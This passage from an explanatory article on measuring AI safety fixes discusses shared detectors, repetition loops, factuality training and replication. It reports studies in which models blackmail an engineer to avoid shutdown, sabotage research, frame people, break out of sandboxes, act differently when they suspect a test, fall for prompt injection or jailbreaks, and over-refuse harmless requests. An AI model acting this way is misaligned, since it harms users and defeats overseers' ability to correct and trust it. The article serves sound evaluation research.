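2. The same rubric, with different judges. The judges may make different slips, but they all overlook whatever the written definition leaves out.
3. The same judge model, with different instructions. If the judge believes a false statement, that statement will probably pass both times.
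4. Related judge models, such as two versions from one company. They probably share some blind spots, because they learned from similar data.
5. The same source of prompts, with unrelated detectors. The test detector may be as accurate as ever, but the model may have improved only on prompts like the ones in its training.

How strongly the training optimizes for the detector's score also matters. In reinforcement learning, a model writes new outputs throughout training and earns a reward for each one that scores well, which gives it many chances to find failures the detector misses. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model trained this way can earn high rewards by exploiting quirks of the scoring. Developers usually limit this by also penalizing the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization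 (DPO), which the paper uses, instead trains the model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. That probably leaves less room for exploitation, but the data still contains the detector's mistakes.

### A phrase list that both trains and scores

In *Antislop* (2025), Paech, Roush and colleagues set out to rid models of overused expressions like "voice barely above a whisper". Their method works as follows:

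1. Have a model write 2,000 stories, and compare how often each word and phrase appears with its frequency in human writing. In stories by Google's Gemma-3-12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common as in human text.
2. Put the most overused expressions on a ban list.
3. Have the model write again. Whenever a banned expression appears, go back to the token that started it and record that token along with plausible alternatives.
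4. Train the model to prefer the alternatives at that one position. The training algorithm, final token preference optimization (FTPO), holds the rest of the vocabulary close to its original scores.
5. Count how often the banned expressions appear before and after training.

On Gemma-3-12B, banned expressions became 83% to 92% rarer, depending on the length of the ban list. The reduction was 89% for Mistral Small and 66% for Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained only the output layer of the Llama model because it was prone to damage. The test prompts were new, and a different set of writing prompts gave comparable results. But the researchers used the same ban list to select the training examples and to define the score, which is the closest way for training and test to share a detector.

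Whether that is a problem depends on the claim. No detector could be better than the list for checking whether the model has mostly stopped using the listed expressions, but the list is a poor test of whether the model's prose is less clichéd, because a model could drop "Elara" and call every princess "Isolde" instead. The researchers tried to prevent this by training toward several alternatives at once. They could check directly by building a new list from the trained model's stories and seeing whether new expressions had become just as overused.

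Paech and colleagues also measured effects other than the removal of banned expressions. With an 8,000-item ban list, the two training methods looked almost equal on removal alone, at 81% for DPO and 83% for FTPO. But vocabulary diversity fell to 74% of its original level with DPO and only to 95% with FTPO. On a test of very long stories, DPO cut the model's score from 51 to 27, while the FTPO version scored 52.

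An experiment with FTPO's settings produced an even larger disagreement. GPT-5 graded the writing for things like coherence and repetition, on a scale up to 100:

| Training on Gemma-3-12B | Banned expressions removed | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 |
| Default settings | 84.5% | 67.9 |
| Stronger limit on changes to the trained tokens | 55.9% | 69.7 |
| No limit on changes to the trained tokens | 94.5% | 39.7 |
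| No cutoff once the alternatives are winning | 98.2% | 19.6 |

The version with the largest reduction was close to useless for writing. At the default settings, the outside measures stayed roughly level. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on school math problems was 88.8% before FTPO and between 87.6% and 88.9% after, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test was 59.0% before and between 55.9% and 59.2% after. These results are good evidence that FTPO removed the expressions without doing much damage, but not that the writing got better.

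### The rule behind Antidoom

Antidoom, Liquid AI's method for reducing doom loops, is adapted from Antislop. Sam Paech worked on both. The company generates answers to prompts that tend to cause looping, then searches the answers for passages that repeat at least four times. It finds the first token of the first repeat, often a word like "Wait" or "So", and uses FTPO to train the model to prefer up to 20 alternatives at that point.

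The position matters because each repetition makes the next one more likely. At the first repeat, other continuations still have a realistic chance. After a few rounds, the looping tokens have a probability close to 1, and even random sampling rarely breaks the loop. Liquid AI also limits how often the most common loop-starting tokens appear in the training data, because suppressing them too strongly damages reasoning. The word "the" alone started 11% of the loops in its early LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint.

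Liquid AI measured the drop in looping on that checkpoint and on Qwen3.5-4B by counting answers with "degenerate repetition", but didn't specify in its announcement how it identified them. If it used the same four-repeat rule, a model's score could have improved because the model began getting stuck without repeating itself exactly.

The best evidence against this is that scores on other tests rose for both models. A model that was still looping but varying its wording would run out of space before answering, so it shouldn't get more answers right. Liquid AI attributes the gains entirely to the reduction in looping, since the training taught the model no new math or code. "Entirely" is probably too strong, because changing how often a model writes "Wait" or "Alternatively" could affect its reasoning in other ways. But the higher scores make it unlikely that most of the reduction came from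 models rewording their loops.

### What a rule for exact repeats can miss

Antidoom's rule has been tested on other kinds of text. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had reviewers read 81 outputs, mostly factual lists written by Gemma 4 models, without knowing what any detector had decided. The reviewers judged 44 of the outputs repetitive. Antidoom's rule flagged 26 of those 44 (59%) and wrongly flagged one of the other 37.

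Twelve of the 18 misses were lists that ended up repeating a single answer. For example, when the researchers asked the smallest Gemma 4 model for the 88 constellations, it got most of the first 47 right and then answered "Volans" 41 times in a row. The researchers call this a soft loop, while a tight loop repeats the same words exactly. A rule for exact repeats doesn't detect the soft loop because the number at the start of each line keeps changing. The other six misses involved long blocks of text that repeated.

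The researchers deliberately mixed flagged and unflagged outputs in the sample, so 59% isn't an estimate of the rule's general sensitivity. The rule also seems better suited to the prompts it was made for. On 400 prompts from Liquid AI's training mix, it flagged 181 of Qwen3.5-4B's outputs. The detector that Lazaridis and colleagues built for both tight and soft loops flagged 74, and Antidoom's rule missed only three of those.

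A detector that misses the same share of loops before and after a fix doesn't distort the relative reduction, but a fix can change that share. This happened to the researchers' own detector. They fixed the models by editing a few internal components, such as individual neurons. They tried many edits and chose among them mainly by how far each lowered the detector's count, so the detector shaped the fix even though there was no training.

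The edits worked well when the researchers capped answers at about 1,500 tokens. They then gave the two larger models, 26B and 31B, between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens on the three listing prompts most likely to cause trouble. The results for 48 runs of each version were:

| | 26B before | 26B after | 31B before | 31B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a loop | 17 | 10 | 26 | 12 |
| Unflagged, but still correcting itself at the limit | 17 | 29 | 6 | 26 |
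| Never finished (total) | 34 | 39 | 32 | 38 |

Flagged loops fell by 41% on the 26B model and by 54% on the 31B model, but slightly more runs failed to finish. The increases in unfinished runs are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of a decrease. The edited models kept revising the same uncertain fact in new words instead of repeating one phrase. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the models often don't know the fact, and that an edit against repetition can't supply it.

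The formula for circular evaluation fits these numbers. If every unfinished run counts as a failure, the detector's sensitivity on the 31B model fell from 26 in 32 (81%) to 12 in 38 (32%). The true ratio is 38 ÷ 32, or 1.19, and the sensitivity ratio is 0.39. Multiplying them gives 0.46, which is the reported 54% reduction. (The researchers built the detector to find repetition, not unfinished answers, so it did the job they had designed it for.)

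In the same experiment, the edit may also have removed a useful habit. When listing constellations, the unedited 31B model often finished its reasoning by checking the end of the alphabet and noting that there were none under W, X, Y or Z. The detector mistook the repeated "(none)" for a collapsed list. With a 4,000-token limit, the unedited model produced the complete list in five of eight runs, while the edited model still did so in only one. Eight runs are too few to be sure, but a fix chosen partly on the basis of a detector's false positives can be expected to cause this sort of damage.

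### Sharing only the prompts

Lazaridis and colleagues also tested a fix on the same prompts they had used to choose it. Reversing one neuron in the smallest model removed all 13 loops in 128 answers on those prompts. On six other prompts, four of them rewordings of the originals, the same edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4 in 96 answers. It fixed five loops and caused three new ones.

The edits the researchers finally selected held up better. Across all four models, loops fell by 88% on the prompts used for selection, from 51 to 6 in 512 answers, and by 74% on the other six prompts, from 46 to 12 in 384. But all the loops on those six came from the reworded prompts. The two prompts on new subjects, US states and chemical elements, caused no loops before or after the edits, so they couldn't show an improvement.

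Sharing prompts between training and test sometimes makes almost no difference. jiguack tested an Antidoom-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B on 100 math problems and reported that accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. Seventy of those problems later turned out to have supplied training data. On 153 problems that had not been used for training, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 68.0%, a gain of 13.8 points instead of 14. The overlap may have mattered so little because the training adjusted single tokens where loops began and gave the model no answers to memorize.

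### Factuality training and its fact-checkers

A ban list is complete by definition, and exact loops are easy to spot. False statements are harder to detect, because doing so requires checking them against the facts. Tian and colleagues used FactScore, an automatic fact-checker. GPT-3.5 splits a passage into separate claims, a smaller model checks each claim against Wikipedia, and the score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

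For each prompt, the researchers sampled several responses from a Llama model, treated the one with the higher score in each pair as preferred, and trained the model with DPO. They then used the FactScore procedure to count correct and incorrect claims about people and medical conditions that hadn't appeared in training. The trained model's error rate was 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions.

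The test biographies were about people held out of training, but the same fact-checker scored the training and test biographies. Tian and colleagues point out that fact-checkers of this kind agree well with human judgments. That agreement is more reassuring about the training data than about the test, because it was measured in earlier work on other models' writing. A fact-checker can agree with people less about biographies from a model trained on its verdicts than about ordinary biographies.

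For comparison, the researchers trained a second version without Wikipedia. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from the model, and used the share that agreed as a measure of confidence. This version was not trained on the Wikipedia check that FactScore used to grade it, although GPT-3.5 extracted the claims in both training and grading. The version trained on FactScore was the only one that gave more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones on both tasks, though the version trained on confidence narrowly missed doing so. Part of FactScore's advantage may come from using it for both training and grading, but Wikipedia may also be a better guide to the truth than the model's own confidence.

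A more recent method, from *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), has a similar overlap. It starts with pairs of responses in which people or models have already picked a favorite. GPT-4o-mini labels every response as factual or hallucinated. If the favorite is hallucinated and the other response is factual, the method makes the factual one the favorite. Training then gives extra weight to pairs that differ in factuality.

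GPT-4o-mini also scored the test. It rated each answer from 0 to 10, and anything below 5 counted as a hallucination. By this measure, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, an 80% reduction, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 7.2% to 0.8%, an 89% reduction. If GPT-4o-mini rates a popular myth as true, answers that repeat the myth could pass as factual in both the training data and the test.

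Using the same judge to label the training data and score the test didn't guarantee an improvement. Gemma-2-2B's hallucination rate still rose from 9.8% to 11.6%.

Chaduvula and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its multiple-choice version has fixed answers, so it doesn't need a judge. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, so wrong answers fell by 17%. With 500 questions, a rise that large is unlikely to be luck, so at least part of the improvement is real. But choosing between prepared answers is a different task from writing one, so the gap between 17% and 89% doesn't measure how much the judge overstated the improvement.

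### When sharing does little harm

Developers have good reasons to use the same detector for training and testing. It may be the best one available, and a weaker replacement would add its own errors. Reusing it also lets them check whether training had the intended effect. If a model still uses the banned phrases after being trained against them, the method has failed, regardless of other test results.

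The harm from using the same detector in training and testing depends mainly on how much of the failure the detector's definition misses. It misses almost nothing when the failure is the use of a listed phrase. It also misses little when the failure is exact loops, though "the model gets stuck" covers much more than that. It misses far more when the failure is hallucination, because no judge can verify every fact. A model can also reduce its errors by claiming less. Chaduvula and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B became slightly less helpful as its hallucination rate fell.

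Using the same detector for training and testing is much less worrying when something the detector didn't measure also improves. This happened in Antidoom, where the models solved more problems. In Antislop, the other measures mostly held steady, which rules out serious damage but doesn't confirm the benefit.

### Tests that break the circle

The easiest check is to measure the failure again with a second detector that works differently from the first. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) discusses this kind of circularity in search engines, where one language model may help to rank the documents and then judge the ranking. A high score may then show only that the model's judgments match its own rankings. Dietz and colleagues call for tests that measure the size of this effect.

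One way to estimate how much sharing a detector inflated the reduction is to divide the shared detector's ratio of the failure rate after training to the rate before by the same ratio from an independent detector. If the shared detector finds a fall from 8% to 1% and an accurate independent check finds a fall from 10% to 5%, the result is 0.125 ÷ 0.5, or 0.25. The shared detector caught 80% of failures before training and catches 20% now, a quarter of its earlier share. A result close to 1 would mean that sharing the detector had done little to inflate the reduction.

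Lazaridis and colleagues provide figures for such a comparison on Qwen3.5-4B, where they edited 100 neurons and tested the model on the 400 prompts from Liquid AI's mix:

| Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops flagged by Antidoom's rule | 181 | 104 | 43% |
| Loops flagged by the researchers' own detector | 74 | 42 | 43% |
| Answers that hit the length limit | 305 | 234 | 23% |

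The two detectors give different loop rates but about the same relative reduction, so the 43% probably doesn't depend on the quirks of either. Unfinished answers fell by less than loops did, because many outputs that stopped looping still didn't finish. Of the 111 outputs that no longer looped by Antidoom's rule, 57 came to a natural end and 54 still ran to the limit. Some of those 54 may have been making progress and needed a higher limit to finish. When the researchers repeated Antidoom's own training on the same model, both detectors again showed that loops had become much rarer.

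Blind human labeling, done as in the audit described earlier, is slower than automatic detection but can catch failures that no detector has a rule for. The usual objection is cost, which is a better reason to automate labeling for training than for the test. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography, and 505 biographies cost about $2,000. At those rates, checking the 2,960 biographies in their training data would have taken about 444 hours and cost almost $12,000. Checking one biography from each of two models for all 59 people in the test would take about 18 hours and cost less than $500.

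It also helps to measure an outcome that the failure should affect but that doesn't depend on the detector, such as whether answers are correct, how many runs finish, or how long they take. No single outcome is enough. jiguack found that in 18 of 153 long runs, the untrained model reached the correct answer and then kept rechecking it until it hit the length limit. All 18 count as successes when measured by accuracy, although the user would have waited for thousands of unnecessary tokens. The scoring software also had a bug that erased the official answer to some problems, so a run that never gave an answer could count as correct.

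## Checking whether the fix reaches beyond the tested failure

An independent detector can confirm that a failure became rarer on a test. For some failures, that is all a user needs to know. But blackmail in a staged scenario matters mainly because a model that blackmails a fictional engineer might also do harm outside staged tests. To support a claim about that wider risk, a developer has to show that the fix also reduced other failures without creating new problems.

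### How Anthropic trained Claude not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in fictional scenarios, models from across the industry sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its own Claude 4 models had the same problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compares several ways of training a model out of this behavior.

They mainly measured the average failure rate across three scenarios. In each one the model works on its own with software tools and comes across an unethical way to pursue its goal:

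- Blackmail: the model learns from emails that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it, and that Kyle is having an affair. It fails if it threatens to expose the affair.
- Research sabotage: the model has an opportunity to sabotage research, for example on cancer.
- Framing for crimes: the model has an opportunity to frame someone for a crime.

Claude Sonnet 4 had an average failure rate of 22%. The researchers first tried the obvious fix of training it on similar scenarios. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them. In one, an AI that assesses damaged boats is about to be compared with a rival system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. A judge removed every response in which the model took the opportunity to misbehave, and the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. The failure rate fell only to 15%, although every training example showed an AI passing up an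 opportunity much like those in the test.

The researchers then produced new responses by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules. They deleted those instructions before training. The new responses included reasoning about ethics and values instead of merely ignoring the unethical option. Training on the best set of these reduced the failure rate to about 3%, and roughly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

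In a final dataset, a user with an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and no AI faces a temptation itself. For example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automatic defenses should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but says the people responsible for the grid should set the limit.

| Training data | Tokens | Failure rate in the three scenarios | Relative reduction |
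|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% | |
| Similar scenarios, responses that resist | 30 million | 15% | 32% |
| Similar scenarios, responses that explain their values | 29 million | about 3% | about 86% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% | about 95% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% | about 95% |

The datasets in the last two rows had similar results on the tested failure but different effects on other behavior. Anthropic also runs an automated assessment that covers many other kinds of misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios similar to the test did not reduce misalignment on this held-out assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall result for misaligned behavior, despite using far less training data.

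The advice data wasn't completely independent of the test, though. The researchers started from a summary of the problem, which was that the model would take extreme action to advance its own interests. They also compared many datasets on the three scenarios, so their best result may be partly due to selection. The broader assessment is better evidence that the advice helped.

The subject of the training data doesn't explain the whole effect either. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants Claude to think and act. Without that step, the failure rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

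An easy way to check for a narrow fix is to change a detail of the test that shouldn't matter. In a version of the research sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. Its earlier safety training seems to have been partly specific to the character called Claude, so a test that always used that name would have made the model look safer than it was.

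### When passing a test stops being informative

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate came close to zero, but in situations far from its training scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models, which did not have this training. Its low blackmail rate was a poor guide to its behavior in other situations. The comparison doesn't show that the scenario training caused the difference between the models, because they differ in many other ways.

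Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a company's candidate models have a broad tendency to misbehave. On a blackmail test that wasn't used in training, 90% of those models fail, and so do 5% of the others. A model that passes then has about a 10% chance of having the broad tendency, because 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.95) is about 0.10.

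Now suppose the company trains every candidate on similar blackmail scenarios. The training doesn't change the broad tendency, but 95% of the models that have it now pass the test, as do 99% of the models without it. A model that passes therefore has a 49% chance of having the broad tendency. The company would have assumed 50% before the test, so it has learned almost nothing.

Training directly on a failure makes sense when that failure is the only concern. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of vulnerability to one specific jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. Doom loops are similar, since users mostly want the loops to stop. Blackmail is different because Anthropic treats it as a symptom of a much broader problem.

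### Fixes that carried over to other tests

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, a reduction of 71%. That is smaller than 95% and still leaves a lot of blackmail, but it is better evidence of a broad improvement because the training looked so little like the test. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

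OpenAI ran a larger test of whether good behavior spreads, described in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model write realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 fields, including medicine, law and engineering, and each came with criteria for a good response. The researchers then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power, one on standard training data alone and the other with 5% of that data replaced by the new conversations.

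The researchers compared the models on 53 tests that other people had built or that OpenAI had developed separately. The model with the new data did better on 44 of them (83%) and gained an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Even if the training did nothing, two or three of the 53 comparisons would probably pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. After a correction for this, 30 improvements and 3 declines were still significant.

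A model trained on truthfulness might do better on a deception test because the two are closely related. To test whether improvements carry over to less related behavior, the researchers trained another model in which the 5% contained only health conversations. It beat the standard model on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. On a test that gives the model impossible coding tasks and checks whether it cheats, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is perfect, which is a big improvement but still far from reliable.

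The design also separates the effect of the conversations from the effect of rewarding good behavior in them. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model improved significantly on none of ten representative tests, compared with seven under the original rewards.

Sixteen of the 53 tests used prompts from real traffic, so they are the better guide to what users would notice. The model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 points on the other 37 tests.

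### Testing a fix with a different audit and a larger model

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, describes a project in Anthropic's fellows program that checked its fixes in several ways. The researchers set up AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to invent training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or other data).

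Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They could train a small open model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. A method could score above zero only if it improved the results on all of the benchmarks.

The researchers then checked whether the best methods worked elsewhere:

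1. They used a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model.
2. They ran Petri, an audit in which another model invents new scenarios and a judge rates the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 (best) to 10. In three-turn audits, the rating for prompt injection improved from 8.7 to 2.1, and the rating for deception improved from 7.5 to about 5.7.
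3. They applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains on the held-out benchmark carried over.

The Petri results are the cleanest of these because the researchers did not use Petri to choose anything, whereas they had used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods. The Petri results also show that improvements can vary a lot in size between failures, since the deceptive model remained fairly deceptive.

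The researchers also looked at what happens when the agents have only one benchmark to improve. A team working on prompt injection found a method that cut the failure rate on its benchmark by 71%. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the failure rate rose by 12% on one and fell by 2% on the other. The improvement did not carry over, even though all three benchmarks supposedly measured the same failure.

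The result was similar for jailbreaks. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and the typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark, 24% on another and 79% on the third. When the researchers ran each team's winning method on three measures that the team hadn't worked on, the average change was close to zero.

A reader with limited time can start by asking for one result on a different test of the same failure. If a developer claims that a model is generally safer, tests of other failures matter too.

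### Counting refusals and unanswered questions

A developer can reduce false answers by training a model to say "I don't know" more often, and harmful replies by training it to refuse more requests. Both changes can be worthwhile, but they may remove answers that users needed. A failure rate alone can't show how much of the reduction involved losing those answers.

Here is an invented example in which two new versions of a model both make 50% fewer false statements than the old one on the same 100 questions:

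| | Old version | New version A | New version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| False answers | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| No answer | 10 | 30 | 55 |
| Share of attempted answers that are correct | 56% | 71% | 56% |

Version A declines only questions that the old version got wrong, so it gives 20 fewer false answers and keeps all the correct ones. Version B declines half the questions that the old version attempted, whether or not it would have answered them correctly. It is no more accurate when it does answer, and the user loses 25 correct answers to avoid 20 false ones.

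The first three rows are enough to tell these versions apart, so a developer who reports a fall in false answers should publish all three rows. For long answers, readers can make the same distinction using counts of correct and incorrect claims, like those Tian and colleagues reported.

In the automated researchers' work on jailbreaks, Yueh-Han and colleagues checked whether each method made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, methods that failed this check closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29% for methods that passed. On another benchmark, StrongREJECT, the figures were 95% and 43%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, while passing required at least 58%. A report that left out the results on harmless requests would have made the models that refused too much look like the best ones.

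The same thing happened when agents worked on ten failures at once in a larger model, GLM-4-32B. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 on the combined safety measure, while one that the researchers rejected for refusing too often scored 48.0.

OpenAI's trait training had a milder version of this drawback. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on their alignment tests, where refusing is often the right response, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But refusals don't account for all of the benefit. On prompts that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

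To compare a benefit with a cost like this, a reader needs to put both on the same footing. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a fix cuts the share of harmful requests that the model answers from 20% to 5%. Suppose the fix also raises refusals of acceptable requests from 1.5% to 2.7%, as if every refusal in OpenAI's everyday chats had been a mistake. Over a million requests:

| | Requests | Before | After | Change |
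|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 150 fewer |
| Acceptable requests refused | 999,000 | 14,985 | 26,973 | 11,988 more |

The developer could advertise a 75% reduction in harmful replies while users got about 80 extra refusals for each harmful reply avoided. That could be a good trade if the harmful replies explain how to make a weapon and the refusals are a minor annoyance, but it would be a bad one if the "harmful" replies were mildly rude jokes. If one request in 20 were harmful, as might happen on a service that attracts abuse, users would get only about 1.5 extra refusals per harmful reply avoided.

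A claim that a model refuses fewer requests needs a check in the opposite direction, and should be reported with the rate of harmful requests that get through. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. The drop is good news only if Anthropic is right about the safeguards.

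Other side effects are easier to miss. Yueh-Han and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced scores in math, general knowledge or instruction following. But the instruction-following test had only 200 prompts, so a method could lose around 10 points and still pass. Scores on that test fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single drop was conclusive, and the ten results share prompts and some starting models, but the drop across all ten suggests that the fixes made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. The results of OpenAI's trait training are more encouraging, since the model matched or beat the standard one on every test of ability the researchers ran.

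### When the model suspects a test

A fix can also seem to reach further than it does because the model recognizes many kinds of tests. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. To test whether models stayed inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, a relative reduction of 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3%, so the low rate isn't unique to the new model.

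But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The result also matters to people without access to Mythos, because Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone, is the same underlying model with extra safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

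A model can suspect it is being tested without mentioning it, so Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during a separate set of behavioral audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that a judge linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

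A rough calculation shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose Mythos 5.2 recognized the test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of them. All of its failures would then come from the other 57%, where its failure rate would be 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or 5.4%. That would still be 86% below Mythos 5's rate. If it instead recognized the test in 90% of the scenarios, its failure rate in the rest would be 31%, only about a fifth lower than Mythos 5's. (This assumes that recognition didn't also lower Mythos 5's rate.)

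Neither share comes from the sandbox scenarios, and recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Mythos 5.2 may well be much less likely to break out of a sandbox in real use. To find out how much less likely, Anthropic would have to measure how the model's behavior changes when it is more or less suspicious of being tested, or check what it does in real work. OpenAI's tests with prompts from real traffic partly address the same problem, because artificial-looking prompts can't explain the improvement there. But Jagadeesh and colleagues don't rule out that their model recognized some of those tests too.

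## Comparing the claim with later replications

One team usually chooses the model, prompts, detector and settings for its own test, so a mistake in any of them can survive until somebody else tries the fix. A replication is a later test of the same claim. What it can show depends on what the new test changes:

| What changes | What the replication tests | What could explain a worse result |
|---|---|---|
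| Nothing | Whether the original measurement was right | Luck, a bug or an unreported setting |
| The model | Whether the method works on other models | The method suits the first model |
| The test or the detector | Whether the failure became rarer, or only one measure of it | The fix is narrow, or the first detector flattered it |
| The comparison | Whether the fix deserves the credit and is worth using | Something cheaper works as well |

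Most replications change several things at once. A fix that still works is then more convincing than an exact repeat, but if it fails, it is hard to tell which change was responsible. A poor result also may not contradict the original claim. Liquid AI's drop from 10.2% to 1.4% was for one checkpoint of its own model, so a smaller drop on another company's model would show that the method works less well there, not that Liquid AI measured wrongly.

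The cases in this section can't be used to estimate an overall replication rate. People often retest a claim because it is famous or looks suspicious, and they are less likely to write up an uneventful confirmation. Several published defenses against attacks on language models did much worse when researchers tested them with stronger attacks, but those defenses aren't a random sample of claimed reductions either.

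### Telling a disagreement from chance

Two tests of the same fix will rarely produce the same percentage. To see whether the gap is larger than chance would explain, a reader can reuse the ratio R (the new failure rate divided by the old one) and its standard error *s* from the earlier calculation of confidence intervals:

z = |ln R₁ − ln R₂| ÷ √(s₁² + s₂²)

A value above about 2 means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

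Suppose a developer reports that failures fell from 100 in 1,000 outputs to 20 in 1,000, an 80% reduction. Someone repeats the test with 100 outputs per version and finds a fall from 10 failures to 4, a 60% reduction. The 95% interval runs from an 87% reduction to a 23% increase, so the second result isn't significant on its own. It is still compatible with the first, because the difference between their log risk ratios is 0.69 with a standard error of 0.62, which gives a z of about 1.1. The second test was small, so its lack of significance doesn't mean the claim failed to replicate.

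A somewhat smaller reduction in a replication is also normal, because developers often try several versions of a fix and report the best result, which is partly due to luck.

### Training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs

Language models learn from internet text, including many descriptions of AIs that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models misbehave and whether stories about well-behaved AIs have the opposite effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, varying only the text about AI.

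The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the AI's own values. A model that guessed at random would pick the misaligned action half the time.

The training documents came from the test. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had language models write papers, news stories, film plots and so on about an AI in a similar situation. There were about 2,800 documents per question in which the AI chose the good action, and roughly as many in which it chose the bad one. The other 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents. These are the shares of misaligned choices:

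| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents made up about 1% of the training data, yet they reduced misaligned choices by 80% on the questions they were based on and by 85% on the others. The reduction on the other questions makes it unlikely that the model had merely memorized answers. But the two tests were similar, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format.

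The effect also persisted after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on good documents chose it 9% of the time. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, which most leading developers now rely on. They also trained each model only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

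In March 2026 OpenAI tried the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on 230,000 about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. It then gave all three the same training in reasoning.

On the original questions, the three copies of the new model ranked in the same order as in the original finding. The copy given good documents did best, the copy given none came second, and the copy given bad documents did worst. The gaps were smaller than before, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies also did far better than the 6.9-billion-parameter models, so there was less misbehavior left to remove.

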